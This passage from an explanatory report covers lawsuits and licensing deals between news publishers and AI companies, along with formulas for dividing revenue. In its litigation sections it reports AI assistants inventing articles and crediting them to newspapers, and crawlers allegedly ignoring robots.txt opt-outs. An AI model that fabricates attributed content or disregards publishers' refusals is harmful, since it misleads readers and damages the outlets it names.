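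The Third Circuit upheld that ruling on 29 September 2026 in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, which Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that ROSS's use of them was not fair use, because ROSS used them for a purpose very similar to Westlaw's and wanted to compete directly with it.

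ROSS's tool found passages in judges' opinions and didn't write new text. The court stressed that the case was not about generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, but copyright lawyers expect publishers to test its reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately. A company that trains on news to offer a substitute for newspapers resembles ROSS, so the reasoning would fit it better than a company that uses the same articles to improve a programming assistant. The Third Circuit covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, so judges in New York can follow its ruling but don't have to.

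### The New York Times v. OpenAI and Microsoft

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Its complaint included many examples of GPT-4 reproducing long passages from its articles almost word for word. OpenAI called this kind of copying a rare bug that it was working to remove, and said the Times had triggered it with unnatural prompts, including long extracts from the articles. The examples are good evidence that the model had retained some of the text, but they may be weak evidence that the Times lost readers, because an ordinary reader wouldn't use such prompts.

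Many publishers have since brought similar cases, which Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan is handling together. The plaintiffs include The Intercept, the technology publisher Ziff Davis and newspapers connected to MediaNews Group, according to CJR's *Lawsuit or License?* (2025). In April 2025 Stein let the main copyright claims go ahead and refused to dismiss claims about copying more than three years before the lawsuits, which OpenAI had said were filed too late. He did dismiss a separate state-law claim that the companies had unfairly appropriated the value of the newspapers' work, because federal copyright law overrides most such claims. That claim might have protected information that copyright doesn't cover.

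By November 2026 the publishers were claiming infringement of 10.8 million works and waiting for a summary judgment ruling, Rijo reports. Microsoft has asked for a ruling that training on books and news is fair use, according to Law360's *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use*. The US Justice Department supports the companies' defence. In October the news organisations replied that the companies want to freely copy entire articles, according to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*.

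OpenAI has published excerpts from 20 supporting submissions, by groups ranging from the American Library Association to the US government. In one, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, argued that developers analyse articles instead of copying them to read or distribute. This describes training fairly well, but not an assistant that opens an article and passes the text to a model for an answer. OpenAI's selection left out Wikimedia's brief and any that supported the publishers, so it doesn't show how opinion divides.

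The possible damages are enormous. American law normally allows $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 10.8 million works, even the ordinary minimum would come to:

10,800,000 × $750 = $8.1 billion

At $150,000 a work, the total would be $1.62 trillion. An actual award would probably cover far fewer works, because publishers can claim these sums only for works they registered in time, and a court may count a collection of articles as one work. Still, a small chance of losing billions gives OpenAI a reason to settle.

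A fair use ruling on training might not end the litigation. Publishers could still pursue claims over copying that occurs when AI systems retrieve articles or that appears in their answers, to the extent that Stein's earlier orders left those claims in the case. Two orders in 2026 narrowed the claims. Publishers also continue to file new lawsuits. *News generative AI deals revealed* (Tobitt, 2026) lists USA Today Co, the Seattle Times, Newsday, and the owners of some 400 local titles among the publishers that have recently sued OpenAI. Folha, a Brazilian newspaper, settled its case by signing an agreement with the company.

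### When does a summary copy an article?

Fourteen news and magazine publishers sued Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI models to businesses, in New York in February 2025. Cohere asked the court to dismiss the part of the case about summaries, arguing that they contained only facts. Judge Colleen McMahon refused in November 2025. She found that some of the summaries in the complaint plausibly went beyond the facts by taking the articles' wording or following their structure and style.

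An AI answer saying that the finance minister resigned on Tuesday after losing a cabinet vote gives only facts. A five-paragraph answer that presents the same details as the broadcaster's article, in the same order and with a few synonyms, might infringe the broadcaster's copyright. McMahon decided only that the publishers could try to prove infringement, not that Cohere had infringed. Cohere hadn't asked her to dismiss the claims about word-for-word copying.

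Perplexity faces a similar argument in several countries. Its assistant searches the web to answer nearly every question, so the cases against it concern retrieval and output more than training. Dow Jones, which publishes the Wall Street Journal, and the New York Post sued it in October 2024, and the New York Times and CNN have since sued it too. In Italy, the broadcasting company RTI and the film company Medusa accuse Perplexity of training on their audiovisual content. All of these claims are pending. Perplexity responded to the Dow Jones case by saying that media companies want to own publicly reported facts and charge everyone for using them.

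American judges have begun to distinguish between asking bots to stay out and blocking them. US law forbids bypassing technology that controls access to a copyrighted work. Ziff Davis claimed that OpenAI broke this rule by ignoring robots.txt, but Judge Stein dismissed the claim in December 2025 because the file doesn't keep anyone out, any more than a "keep off the grass" sign does. In a case brought by the discussion site Reddit, however, a judge found it plausible that Perplexity had conspired to bypass access controls through companies that scrape data, as Tobitt reports. A publisher with a paywall or a server that refuses bots is therefore in a better legal position than one that relies on robots.txt, at least for this kind of claim.

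Three Japanese newspapers, Yomiuri, Nikkei and Asahi, sued Perplexity in August 2025. Yomiuri's claim shows how a publisher can put a price on retrieval. It alleges that Perplexity took 119,467 articles from its site between February and June 2025, and it values each at 16,500 yen, which was then about $110:

119,467 × 16,500 yen = 1,971,205,500 yen

That is about 1.97 billion yen. The whole claim is for roughly 2.17 billion yen, which matches that figure plus 10%, a common allowance for legal costs in Japan. The calculation is simple, but like Cloudflare's charge per crawl, it ignores how often the AI company later uses each article. No court has accepted or rejected the figure, so it is still only Yomiuri's opening demand.

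### Invented text under a newspaper's name

Copyright is badly suited to false attribution. If an assistant makes up an article and credits it to a newspaper, it hasn't copied the newspaper's text. Some American publishers have therefore turned to trademark law, which protects the names and logos customers use to identify where a product comes from.

Publishers argue that when an AI model attributes invented text to a newspaper, readers will be confused and believe the newspaper wrote or approved it. They also argue dilution, meaning that attaching a famous name to poor work damages the name even if no reader is confused. In its complaint, the Times says that a GPT model made up a January 2020 Times article about a possible link between orange juice and a type of cancer. In the Cohere case, the publishers say that Cohere's model credited the Guardian with an article that confused the October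 2023 attack on the Nova music festival in Israel with a 2020 mass shooting in Nova Scotia.

Courts have been fairly receptive to publishers' trademark claims so far. In April 2025, Judge Stein let the New York Daily News and its sister papers pursue their dilution claims, and in November Judge McMahon let the publishers' trademark claims against Cohere proceed. Cohere had argued that it was only using the publishers' names to refer to them, which trademark law allows. That defence is reasonable when an assistant correctly cites the Guardian, but much weaker when the Guardian never published the article. Both rulings came at the dismissal stage, so the publishers still have to show that real readers were misled or that their trademarks were harmed.

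In November 2025, Britain's High Court ruled in a case that the image library Getty Images had brought against Stability AI. It found that Stability AI had infringed Getty's trademarks because earlier versions of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, produced some pictures with imitations of Getty's watermark. Taylor Wessing's *AI & Copyright Case Tracker* notes that Getty couldn't show that later versions would do this in real use. An assistant that puts a newspaper's name on an invented story is doing something similar, so this seems the most useful precedent for publishers worried about false attribution. The ruling also shows how a company can limit its liability by improving its product before trial.

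American publishers have also sued over the removal of credit from their articles. Federal law forbids removing an author's name, a title or similar details from a work in order to hide infringement. The news sites Raw Story and AlterNet claimed that OpenAI had removed such details from their articles in its training data. Judge McMahon dismissed the claim in November 2024 because the sites hadn't shown any concrete harm. That same month, another New York judge let The Intercept pursue much the same claim against OpenAI.

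None of these laws gives a publisher a general right to accurate answers. An assistant that named Francis as pope after his death was wrong, but it didn't misuse anyone's trademark unless it attributed the error to a particular outlet. If an assistant paraphrases a broadcaster's report inaccurately and credits nobody, the broadcaster may have no claim over the mistake.

### Training and opt-outs in Europe

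In the EU, which doesn't use the four-factor test, AI companies rely on the text and data mining exception in the 2019 copyright directive. It permits automated analysis only if the company has lawful access to a work and the owner hasn't opted out. For works on the web, the opt-out must take a suitable form, such as a machine-readable one. Scientific research organisations have a separate exception, which owners can't opt out of.

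The EU approach gives AI companies more certainty than fair use and gives publishers a clear way to refuse, provided that they refuse in the right form. National courts have disagreed about what that is. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, lists these decisions:

| Court and year | Opt-out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, 2024 (newspaper publishers v. a news monitoring service) | robots.txt that excluded only certain AI bots | Not valid |
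| Hungary, 2024 (a publisher v. a search engine) | Not in the form the law requires | The search engine could store articles to generate AI snippets |
| Denmark, 2025 (a property site v. a data company) | A statement linked from the site's HTML code | Valid |
| Hamburg, 2025 (a photographer v. LAION, which compiles training data) | A statement in ordinary language | Not valid, because software must be able to read it and act on it |

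The photographer has appealed to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. The Dutch ruling is the most worrying for newspapers, since many of them block AI crawlers individually by name. If other courts followed it, a newspaper that blocked fifteen AI bots this way might not count as having opted out of text and data mining.

Even when a copyright exception allows a company to analyse works, it may not cover copies that the model retains. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, a German collecting society for music, against OpenAI. Because ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics of well-known German songs in response to simple prompts, the court held that the model itself contained copies of them. It also held that the exception for analysis didn't allow OpenAI to keep those copies, and that OpenAI was responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers even though users had written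 the prompts.

A week earlier, the High Court in London reached almost the opposite result on Getty's copyright claim. It ruled that Stability AI's model was not an "infringing copy" because the model had never stored copies of the pictures. The evidence partly explains the difference. Getty accepted that no copies were stored, while GEMA could show that ChatGPT reproduced whole lines of lyrics. A model might also reproduce a widely republished news report, but it probably wouldn't reproduce most articles.

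Getty had also dropped its main claim about training, because it had no evidence that Stability AI had trained the model in the UK. A publisher can face the same problem whenever an AI company trains its models abroad, even if the law in the publisher's own country is clear. The Getty ruling is under appeal.

### Like Company v. Google

The EU Court of Justice is considering its first case about generative AI, which involves the Hungarian news publisher Like Company. The company's websites are free to read and earn money from advertising. In July 2023, one of them reported that a singer called Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. A user later asked Google's chatbot Gemini for a summary of the article.

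Gemini described a pool 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep that would hold 1,000 cubic metres of water. It also reported that critics feared for the dolphins and the environment. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, none of this was in the article. (A pool of that size would hold 1,875 cubic metres, so the invented figures didn't even agree with each other.)

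Since 2019, EU law has given press publishers a right, separate from copyright, over companies' online use of their publications. Like Company sued under this right, and the Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice whether it covers training and chatbot answers. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, published an opinion that partly supports each side.

Szpunar considered the questions about training hypothetical. There was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and training isn't an "online use" of a publication. He answered them anyway, and concluded that the text and data mining exception generally permits training. Szpunar (2026), in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, warned that some of his views on hypothetical matters were provisional, so they give Google only limited support. He also accepted robots.txt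 and Google-Extended as ways to opt out, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, a summary on a German website. Even a clause in a site's terms might be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret it, which is more favorable to publishers than the Hamburg ruling.

On retrieval, Szpunar thinks a chatbot's use of an article can infringe the publisher's right if the chatbot reached the article unlawfully, for instance by getting around a paywall, or if its answer reuses the article's expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs to read the original. An answer that only reports facts is lawful if the access was lawful, because the right protects publishers' investment without giving them a monopoly on the news. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), adds that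 the chatbot's provider is responsible if such uses are inherent in its business model or if it hasn't taken credible measures against them.

Google argued that publishers who leave articles open on the web implicitly agree to their use in chatbot answers. Szpunar rejected that argument, and he doesn't think paraphrasing alone makes an answer lawful. But Like Company's own example would probably fail his test, because the company's site has no paywall and much of Gemini's answer consisted of claims that didn't come from the article. Since invented claims aren't copied, a publisher whose article Gemini paraphrased closely and accurately would have a better case than one whose article it badly misreported.

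Google welcomed the opinion on training and said that publishers have extensive controls over how it uses their content. The European Publishers Council replied that publishers shouldn't have to choose between appearing in search and protecting their rights (Kitson, 2026, *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach*). The law professor Thibault Schrepel makes a related criticism in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (2026). He counts 34 assumptions about the market that the opinion relies on, 18 of them without a source. The most important is that publishers can bargain, which no competition authority has found. The criticism is persuasive as far as Google is concerned, since the UK's regulator found that publishers had no realistic option except to let Google crawl them, which makes a right to refuse less useful to them.

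The Court of Justice usually follows its advisers but doesn't have to. Its judgment is due in the coming months, and the Hungarian court will then apply it to Like Company's claim. Later in November, Advocate General Szpunar repeated in a Belgian case that a company needs the publisher's consent to reuse an article already on the web (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation*, 2026).

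### Public broadcasters as parties

In November 2024, Canada's public broadcaster, CBC/Radio-Canada, sued OpenAI in Ontario together with its commercial rivals the Globe and Mail, the Canadian Press news agency, and the newspaper groups Torstar and Postmedia. They accuse OpenAI of copying their journalism without permission, getting around technical protections and breaking their websites' terms of use. They want up to 20,000 Canadian dollars for each work, an injunction and a share of OpenAI's profits.

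OpenAI argued that an Ontario court had no authority over the case because it hadn't trained its models in Canada. In November 2025 the court decided that it could hear the claims against most of the OpenAI companies involved. It hasn't ruled on whether OpenAI infringed copyright. Canada's "fair dealing" exception is less open than American fair use because it covers only listed purposes, such as research, education and news reporting. OpenAI's copying would have to fit one of them. A group of Canadian publishers has since sued Anthropic. In Denmark, an industry body that includes the public broadcaster has sued OpenAI.

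The BBC has threatened to sue instead. In June 2025 it wrote to Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, accusing the company of reproducing BBC content word for word. It demanded that Perplexity stop scraping the BBC's site, delete the copies it held and propose compensation, and said it would otherwise seek an injunction. The BBC had used robots.txt to ask two of Perplexity's crawlers to stay out, and said the company was ignoring the request. It also cited its own research into chatbots' answers and said Perplexity's errors damaged its reputation with the people who fund the BBC.

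Perplexity called the BBC's claims "manipulative and opportunistic". It said that the BBC misunderstood technology, the internet and intellectual property law, and was trying to protect Google's monopoly. Perplexity also said that it doesn't build or train foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which assistants run. That would answer a complaint about training, but the BBC mainly objected to Perplexity fetching text from its website and showing it to users.

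## What do licensing deals between publishers and AI companies contain?

In November 2026 Apple named the first 21 news organisations to license their journalism to its new assistant, Siri AI. They included the BBC, which had threatened to sue Perplexity the year before.

A typical licensing deal seems to let an AI company use a publisher's current and archived articles for several years in return for money and links. Almost all the contracts are secret, so outsiders have to infer the terms from announcements, financial results and leaks. The deals settle by contract some questions that courts are still deciding, such as whether an AI company may train a model on a newspaper's archive.

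### What the two sides have to agree on

A publisher and an AI company first have to decide which articles the licence covers. Old articles are useful for training and for background questions, while new ones let an AI assistant answer questions about today's events. News Corp supplies both to OpenAI from titles including the Wall Street Journal, the Times of London and the Australian, according to OpenAI's *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* (2024). The deal doesn't cover News Corp's other businesses, such as book publishing.

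The newspaper might also license articles behind its paywall. In 2023, Axel Springer, the German owner of Bild and Politico, agreed to let ChatGPT summarise articles that its own readers have to pay for. Such articles are worth more to an AI company because it can't lawfully get them for free. But a good summary may lose the newspaper a subscriber, and the fee has to make up for that. The newspaper can't license what it doesn't own, such as an Associated Press report that it paid to publish on its website.

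The two sides also have to agree on whether the AI company may use the articles for training, retrieval, display to users, or some combination of these. Meta's deal with the American broadcaster Newsmax lets it use Newsmax's content both to train its AI search tools and to answer people's searches, according to MediaPost's *Meta Forges AI Content Deal With Newsmax* (2026). OpenAI has been less specific about its deals. It may display News Corp's articles and use them to "enhance its products", which could include training, though neither company said whether it does. When OpenAI announced a deal with the French newspaper Le Figaro in November 2026, it described summaries and excerpts in ChatGPT but didn't mention training.

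Training rights are harder to price than retrieval rights because training is hard to undo. When a retrieval licence ends, the assistant should stop fetching the newspaper's articles. But if a newspaper sells training rights to its whole archive for three years, the AI company can keep using models trained on that archive after the licence ends.

Some deals include technology. Le Figaro plans to introduce ChatGPT Enterprise, the business version of ChatGPT, across various teams. The Guardian planned to do the same when it signed with OpenAI in 2025, and LVMH's media division, which publishes Les Echos and Le Parisien, will do so under the agreement with OpenAI it announced on 16 November 2026. It is unclear from the announcements whether the software counts as part of the payment. If it does, a publisher should value it below its list price, because it costs the AI company less than that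 to supply and the newsroom may not have wanted it. The software also makes journalists more dependent on a company they have to report on.

Most deals last several years, and few seem to be exclusive. The Associated Press has licensed material to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Apple, and News Corp has contracts with OpenAI and Meta. An AI company would have to pay a lot for exclusive rights to a newspaper's reports and would gain little, since its competitors could get most of the same facts from other newspapers.

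### Four ways to pay

| Model | Example | What determines the payment | Main risk to the publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee | News Corp with OpenAI and with Meta | The sum in the contract, however much the AI company uses the articles | Use grows and the fee doesn't |
| Payment by use | Reach with Amazon | How much the AI company uses the publisher's content | Use is low, or the publisher can't check it |
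| Marketplace | Microsoft's Publisher Content Marketplace | Use by any buyer that joins | Few buyers join |
| Revenue share | ProRata, Perplexity's Comet Plus | The product's income and the publisher's share of the credit | The product earns little |

The largest known payments are fixed fees. The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, reported in 2024 that News Corp's deal with OpenAI could be worth more than $250 million over five years, including credits for OpenAI's technology. In March 2026, the Journal reported that News Corp had a three-year deal with Meta worth up to $50 million a year, according to *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026). People Inc., a magazine publisher, calls its contract with Meta a "multi-year, all-you-can-eat flat access deal".

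Even these sums are small compared with News Corp's revenue. If OpenAI and Meta together pay it about $100 million a year, that is $25 million a quarter, or 1.1% of the $2.28 billion in revenue it reported for its latest quarter. The effect on profit is larger, because selling the same articles again costs almost nothing. News Corp's net income that quarter was $215 million, so $25 million before tax would equal about 12% of it.

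CJR notes that the New York Times, which is suing OpenAI, reportedly receives $20–25 million a year from Amazon. People Inc. reported $52.7 million in "licensing and other" revenue for the third quarter of 2026 and named Meta and Apple News as significant contributors. The figure doesn't show how much People Inc. earns from AI, because Apple News is an app for reading articles, not an AI assistant.

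If a deal pays by use, the publisher's income should roughly double when the AI assistant becomes twice as popular, but the publisher gets almost nothing if the assistant fails. Amazon's agreement with Reach, which owns the Daily Mirror and many British local newspapers, works this way. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by MacRumors (2026), Apple proposed multiyear contracts in the summer of 2026 that would pay publishers when Siri AI used their content, and discussed a budget of at least $100 million.

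Microsoft's marketplace is meant to let publishers reach several AI companies without negotiating with each one. The Associated Press, USA Today Co. and People Inc. agreed in 2025 to be its launch partners, and Microsoft was the first buyer, for its assistant Copilot. If Microsoft is the only buyer, selling through the marketplace is much like having a contract with Microsoft, so its value to publishers depends on whether Microsoft's competitors join. Microsoft still signs individual deals, including one with the Australian company Nine Entertainment.

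Under revenue sharing, publishers receive a percentage of what an AI product earns. ProRata, an American startup with its own AI search engine, gives publishers half of its revenue. Perplexity began with a revenue-sharing programme and later added ordinary licences with USA Today Co. and Le Monde. In 2025 it set aside $42.5 million for publishers under Comet Plus, a subscription linked to its Comet web browser.

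### Dividing the income from one answer

Revenue sharing sounds fair, but somebody has to decide how much each outlet contributed to an answer. A publisher's payment can be written as:

payment to publisher *i* = *s* × Σ (*r* × *a*)

Here *r* is the revenue from one answer, *a* is publisher *i*'s share of the credit for that answer, and *s* is the part of the revenue that goes to publishers. The symbol Σ means the sum over all answers. The AI company can read *s* from the contract and estimate *r* from its accounts, but *a* is harder to determine.

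Suppose an AI search engine earns $100,000 in a month from a million answers, or 10 cents each, and pays half to publishers. Publishers then share 5 cents per answer. A user asks why the finance minister resigned, and the search engine writes an answer with ten factual claims, using articles from a public broadcaster, a newspaper and a news agency. Six of the claims appear in all three articles, three only in the broadcaster's, and one only in the newspaper's. The broadcaster reported the resignation first.

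Each claim is worth half a cent, but there are several defensible ways to divide the money:

| Rule | Broadcaster | Newspaper | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay each cited outlet equally | 1.67 cents | 1.67 cents | 1.67 cents |
| Pay only for claims found nowhere else | 1.5 cents | 0.5 cents | 0 |
| Divide shared claims equally | 2.5 cents | 1.5 cents | 1 cent |
| Credit shared claims to the first outlet to report them | 4.5 cents | 0.5 cents | 0 |

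The second rule measures how much worse the answer would be without each article. It leaves 3 of the 5 cents unpaid because the search engine could drop any one source and still have the six shared claims. The third rule gives the same result as the Shapley value, a standard method in game theory that averages each participant's contribution over every order in which the participants could have joined. The fourth rule rewards original reporting best, but it requires a reliable record of who published what first, and it pays nothing to an agency that confirmed the facts independently.

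If the broadcaster contributed to 20,000 such answers in a month, it would earn $300 under the second rule and $900 under the fourth. The choice of rule can therefore triple its income, though at this volume neither amount would cover one reporter's salary.

All four rules also assume that the system can identify which articles it used. In the EBU's 2025 study, Gemini often credited a broadcaster whose pages it hadn't linked to. A payment system that relied on such credits would send money to the wrong outlet. The rules also provide no way to trace a claim that comes from a model's parameters instead of a retrieved page. A fixed fee avoids the problem and is probably the most practical way to pay for training at present.

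CJR reports that Perplexity pays outlets from its pool when people visit their content in Comet, when that content appears in the browser's AI search results, and when Comet's AI agent uses it to complete a task. To add these up, Perplexity has to decide how many appearances in search results are worth one visit. Because the pool is a set amount, each outlet's payment also depends on how much other outlets' content is used. An outlet with 0.1% of the counted use would get $42,500 from a pool of $42.5 million, and half as much if total use doubled while its own stayed the same.

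### The deals of autumn 2026

Apple announced the largest group of deals on 30 November, forming commercial partnerships with publishers including the Associated Press, the BBC, CNN, the Guardian, the Washington Post and the Telegraph. Siri AI will use their past and new reporting in its answers, with links to the sources, and Apple says more publishers will join. Apple didn't disclose the sums or durations, and it didn't mention training. In the summer it proposed paying by use, but it hasn't confirmed that the final contracts do this. If Apple did spend $100 million and divided it equally among the 21 named publishers, each would get just under $5 million, but actual payments could be very unequal, and it isn't clear how many years the budget would cover.

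Anthropic, which had previously refused to pay news publishers, signed a deal with the Associated Press just before the US midterm elections on 3 November. Neither company has publicly described the deal. The known details come from a report in the trade magazine Adweek, which relied on two unnamed people. Ehsan (2026) writes in *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* that Claude gave users up-to-date polling data on election night and credited the agency. *被网站“断粮”，Anthropic首次掏钱买新闻内容授权* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese technology site's account of the same Adweek report, describes the data as election results. In either case, Anthropic seems to have bought a narrow feed of data rather than the agency's journalism in general.

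Condé Nast, which publishes Vogue and the New Yorker, hasn't announced its multi-year deal with Meta. Its departing chief executive, Roger Lynch, disclosed it at a staff meeting of about 5,000 people, according to two people familiar with the matter who spoke to Davies. Meta had signed seven such deals the previous December, with publishers including CNN, Fox News and USA Today. It is now expanding Muse, an assistant that can help people shop, and the consultant David Buttle told Davies that journalism about products and lifestyle could support Meta's shopping features. If that is why Meta wants Condé Nast, the deal is weak evidence of what Meta would pay for political reporting.

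Reach and Google jointly announced their partnership in October. Google will "pay for enhanced content rights" and test experimental AI features with Reach's journalism, according to a statement quoted in *Reach signs Google AI partnership for UK and Irish news content* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Neither company explained what "enhanced" means, which features Google will test, how long the deal lasts or whether payment depends on use. *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) records that CNN signed an AI deal with Google at around the same time.

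Tobitt also lists two OpenAI deals in India. The trade publication E4m reported that one with Bennett, Coleman and Co, publisher of the Times of India, could be worth around $5 million a year, and one with the Indian Express Group $3 million. The first figure is about a tenth of the yearly average that News Corp reportedly gets from OpenAI. Lower advertising and subscription prices in India may explain part of the gap, but outsiders can't tell how much is due to the content and how much to News Corp's stronger bargaining position.

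In Brazil, Folha's lawsuit against OpenAI led to a settlement and a deal, signed shortly after Folha announced a separate deal with Google. Suing evidently didn't rule Folha out as a partner. But without knowing the terms, other publishers can't judge whether the lawsuit raised the price or only prompted OpenAI to negotiate.

AI companies may also get permission to use content without negotiating a licence. In October, Meta published new standard terms for businesses on Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Threads. The terms covered websites "associated with" those businesses' accounts, and publishers feared that a newspaper with a Facebook page would be letting Meta scrape its site and train on it. The day after the first press report, Meta removed the word "train" and limited the stated use to "advertising and business products", according to *Meta delays rollout of updated commercial terms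 amid publishers' collective pushback* (Guaglione, 2026). Publishers were still dissatisfied, and the News/Media Alliance, an American trade body, argued that its members might have to choose between letting Meta use their content for free and losing its audience. Meta replied that the terms didn't change how it crawled websites, and postponed them from 30 October to 20 November.

### Credit, links and mistakes

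Announcements of these deals usually promise credit and links. The Guardian's content appears in ChatGPT as extended summaries with attribution, and Le Figaro's as summaries and excerpts with links to the articles. Siri AI's answers link to the sources it used. These promises address the most common fault the EBU found in 2025, but they are loosely worded. An assistant could meet them by putting three links at the bottom of a long answer, and the reader would not know which outlet had reported which claim.

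The companies have disclosed far less about errors. News Corp agreed to share "journalistic expertise" to help OpenAI maintain high standards, but this doesn't oblige OpenAI to achieve any particular level of accuracy. Le Figaro keeps full control of its own articles, but not of what ChatGPT produces from them. None of the autumn announcements mentions a deadline for correcting mistakes, a penalty for attributing invented text to a publisher, or a right to inspect the AI company's records.

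The contracts are confidential, but they may contain clauses about accuracy. An AI company couldn't honestly promise that its assistant will never misquote a newspaper. It could promise to check quotations, to fetch an article again when the newspaper corrects it, and to fix a reported misattribution within a day or stop showing the newspaper's name until it's fixed.

A newspaper would need access to a record of the AI system's answers to know whether the AI company was complying. Large publishers with good lawyers have probably asked for terms like these. If they got them, secrecy prevents smaller publishers from asking for the same terms and readers from learning what protection a publisher's logo in an answer represents. The contracts also don't show whether AI systems quote licensed articles more accurately than unlicensed ones.

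### Who gets a deal, and who doesn't

The BBC, the Australian Broadcasting Corporation and New Zealand's RNZ are the three public broadcasters on Apple's list. Apple's announcement shows that public broadcasters can supply a commercial assistant under contract, the kind of conditional access many of them have asked for, but it doesn't include the conditions these three obtained. The BBC may have won the right to check how Siri AI presents its reports, or it may have got only links and a fee, like the other publishers.

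The Globe and Mail, Postmedia and the Toronto Star are listed, but Canada's public broadcaster, which is suing OpenAI alongside them, is not. No EU broadcaster is listed either, perhaps mainly because Siri AI isn't yet available on iPhones in the EU.

Most news organisations have no deal. CJR notes that the vast majority can afford neither to negotiate a formal deal nor to sue. A contract needs lawyers whether it is worth $5,000 or $50 million, so AI companies have a strong incentive to begin with the largest groups. Local newspapers can be included if they belong to one of these groups. Apple's list includes the Arizona Republic, the Indianapolis Star and the Tennessean through their owner, USA Today Co. An independent newspaper in a town of similar size would have to wait for Apple's promised additions, join a marketplace or license jointly with other publishers.

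Siri AI works in English, French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish, but only one of the 21 named partners, South Korea's Chosun Daily, comes from outside the English-speaking world. The Associated Press, the BBC and CNN publish in several languages, so Spanish speakers will have some sources, but they may hear about their own country mainly from foreign news organisations. Editor and Publisher's *Apple strikes AI deals with national, international and local news publishers* describes the programme as including national, international and local outlets, which is accurate but makes it sound more evenly spread than it is.

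OpenAI has licensed more non-English content, through deals with Le Figaro, LVMH's newspapers, Axel Springer and Folha, all large publishers in large markets. A newspaper in Latvian or Welsh offers an AI company far fewer users, even though an assistant might need it more because good sources in those languages are scarce.

### Should a publisher sign?

The main argument for signing is that refusing protects very little, because assistants can get most of a newspaper's news elsewhere. A licence also brings income now, while a lawsuit is slow and may fail. The New York Times recorded $4 million in AI litigation costs in its results published in early November, according to Ehsan. That is most of what Amazon reportedly pays it in a quarter. Each contract also gives publishers more evidence that a licensing market exists, which they can use in fair use cases.

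But a publisher that licenses its content may also be helping to build the product that replaces it. A flat fee that looks generous in the first year can look poor by the third if more readers have moved to the AI assistant. The AI company can also decline to renew. Meta paid American publishers for its Facebook News section, then stopped in 2022 when it lost interest in news. Kari McMahon, a media writer cited by CJR, argues that "knee-jerk" deals make it harder for the industry to agree on common standards for licences. A low price accepted by one desperate publisher can also become the starting point for the next negotiation.

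These objections are stronger when a newspaper sells permanent training rights to its archive for a flat fee than when it grants a short-term licence for retrieval, with links and access to usage data, because only the short-term licence leaves it free to refuse later.

Google is offering most major British news publishers confidential deals covering AI training, grounding and AI Mode, according to *The prisoner's dilemma* (Ponsford, 2026). At industry events, most publishers agree that they should hold out together for a fair system of payment, but many are signing privately. An industry source told Ponsford that if a publisher opts out, its competitor gets both the money and the small amount of traffic.

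The prisoner's dilemma is a situation in which each side does better by acting alone, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose that two newspapers each consider an offer from Google, and that the first newspaper's yearly income from AI licences and Google traffic would be:

| | Second newspaper refuses | Second newspaper signs |
|---|---|---|
| First newspaper refuses | £5 million | £1 million |
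| First newspaper signs | £6 million | £3 million |

Each newspaper earns more by signing, whatever the other does. Both therefore sign and get £3 million each, although they would have got £5 million each if both had refused.

The argument depends on Google making a better offer if everyone refuses, which is where the £5 million in the top left corner comes from. Google might not do so, because it could write its answers from foreign newspapers, broadcasters' sites and official documents, and it has the money to wait. It took £21.5 billion in British advertising last year, while news and magazine brands took £1.1 billion between them. If a united refusal would bring each newspaper only £1 million, there is no dilemma, because signing is the better choice.

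Anthropic's deal with the Associated Press is modest evidence that publishers can get AI companies to pay for news by refusing access. Publishers had blocked Anthropic's crawlers to force it to negotiate, and according to IT之家, Claude struggled with questions about current events as a result. Anthropic then paid for news for the first time, but it paid the AP, which already sold its content to OpenAI and Google. No one has disclosed any payment to the publishers that had been blocking the crawlers.

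## Can joint bargaining and regulation win publishers better terms?

Publishers can negotiate as a group so that they don't undercut each other, or they can persuade governments to change the rules under which AI companies negotiate. Both approaches have so far worked better against search engines than against AI companies. Denmark's news industry, which bargains collectively, has interim agreements with five search engines but no deal with OpenAI. British regulation has given publishers more control over Google's use of their articles, but no right to payment.

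### What a refusal is worth

If three outlets report that the finance minister has resigned, an AI company needs only one report to answer most questions about the resignation. A second report helps confirm the details, and a third adds very little.

Suppose access to one outlet's reports is worth 100 to the company, access to two is worth 120, and access to all three is worth 125. An outlet that refuses while the others sign deprives the company of only 125 − 120 = 5. If it splits that amount equally with the company, it gets 2.5. The other two outlets are in the same position, so the three get 7.5 in all.

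If all three refuse together, the company loses the whole 125. The same equal split then gives them 62.5, or about 20.8 each. Writing V(n) for the value of *n* outlets' reports and *s* for the publishers' share of whatever they can withhold:

bargaining separately: 3 × *s* × [V(3) − V(2)]

bargaining together: *s* × [V(3) − V(0)]

Joint bargaining brings in 125 ÷ 15, or about 8.3 times as much as separate bargaining, whatever the value of *s*. If the company negotiates hard and gives up only a fifth, the outlets get 3 separately and 25 together.

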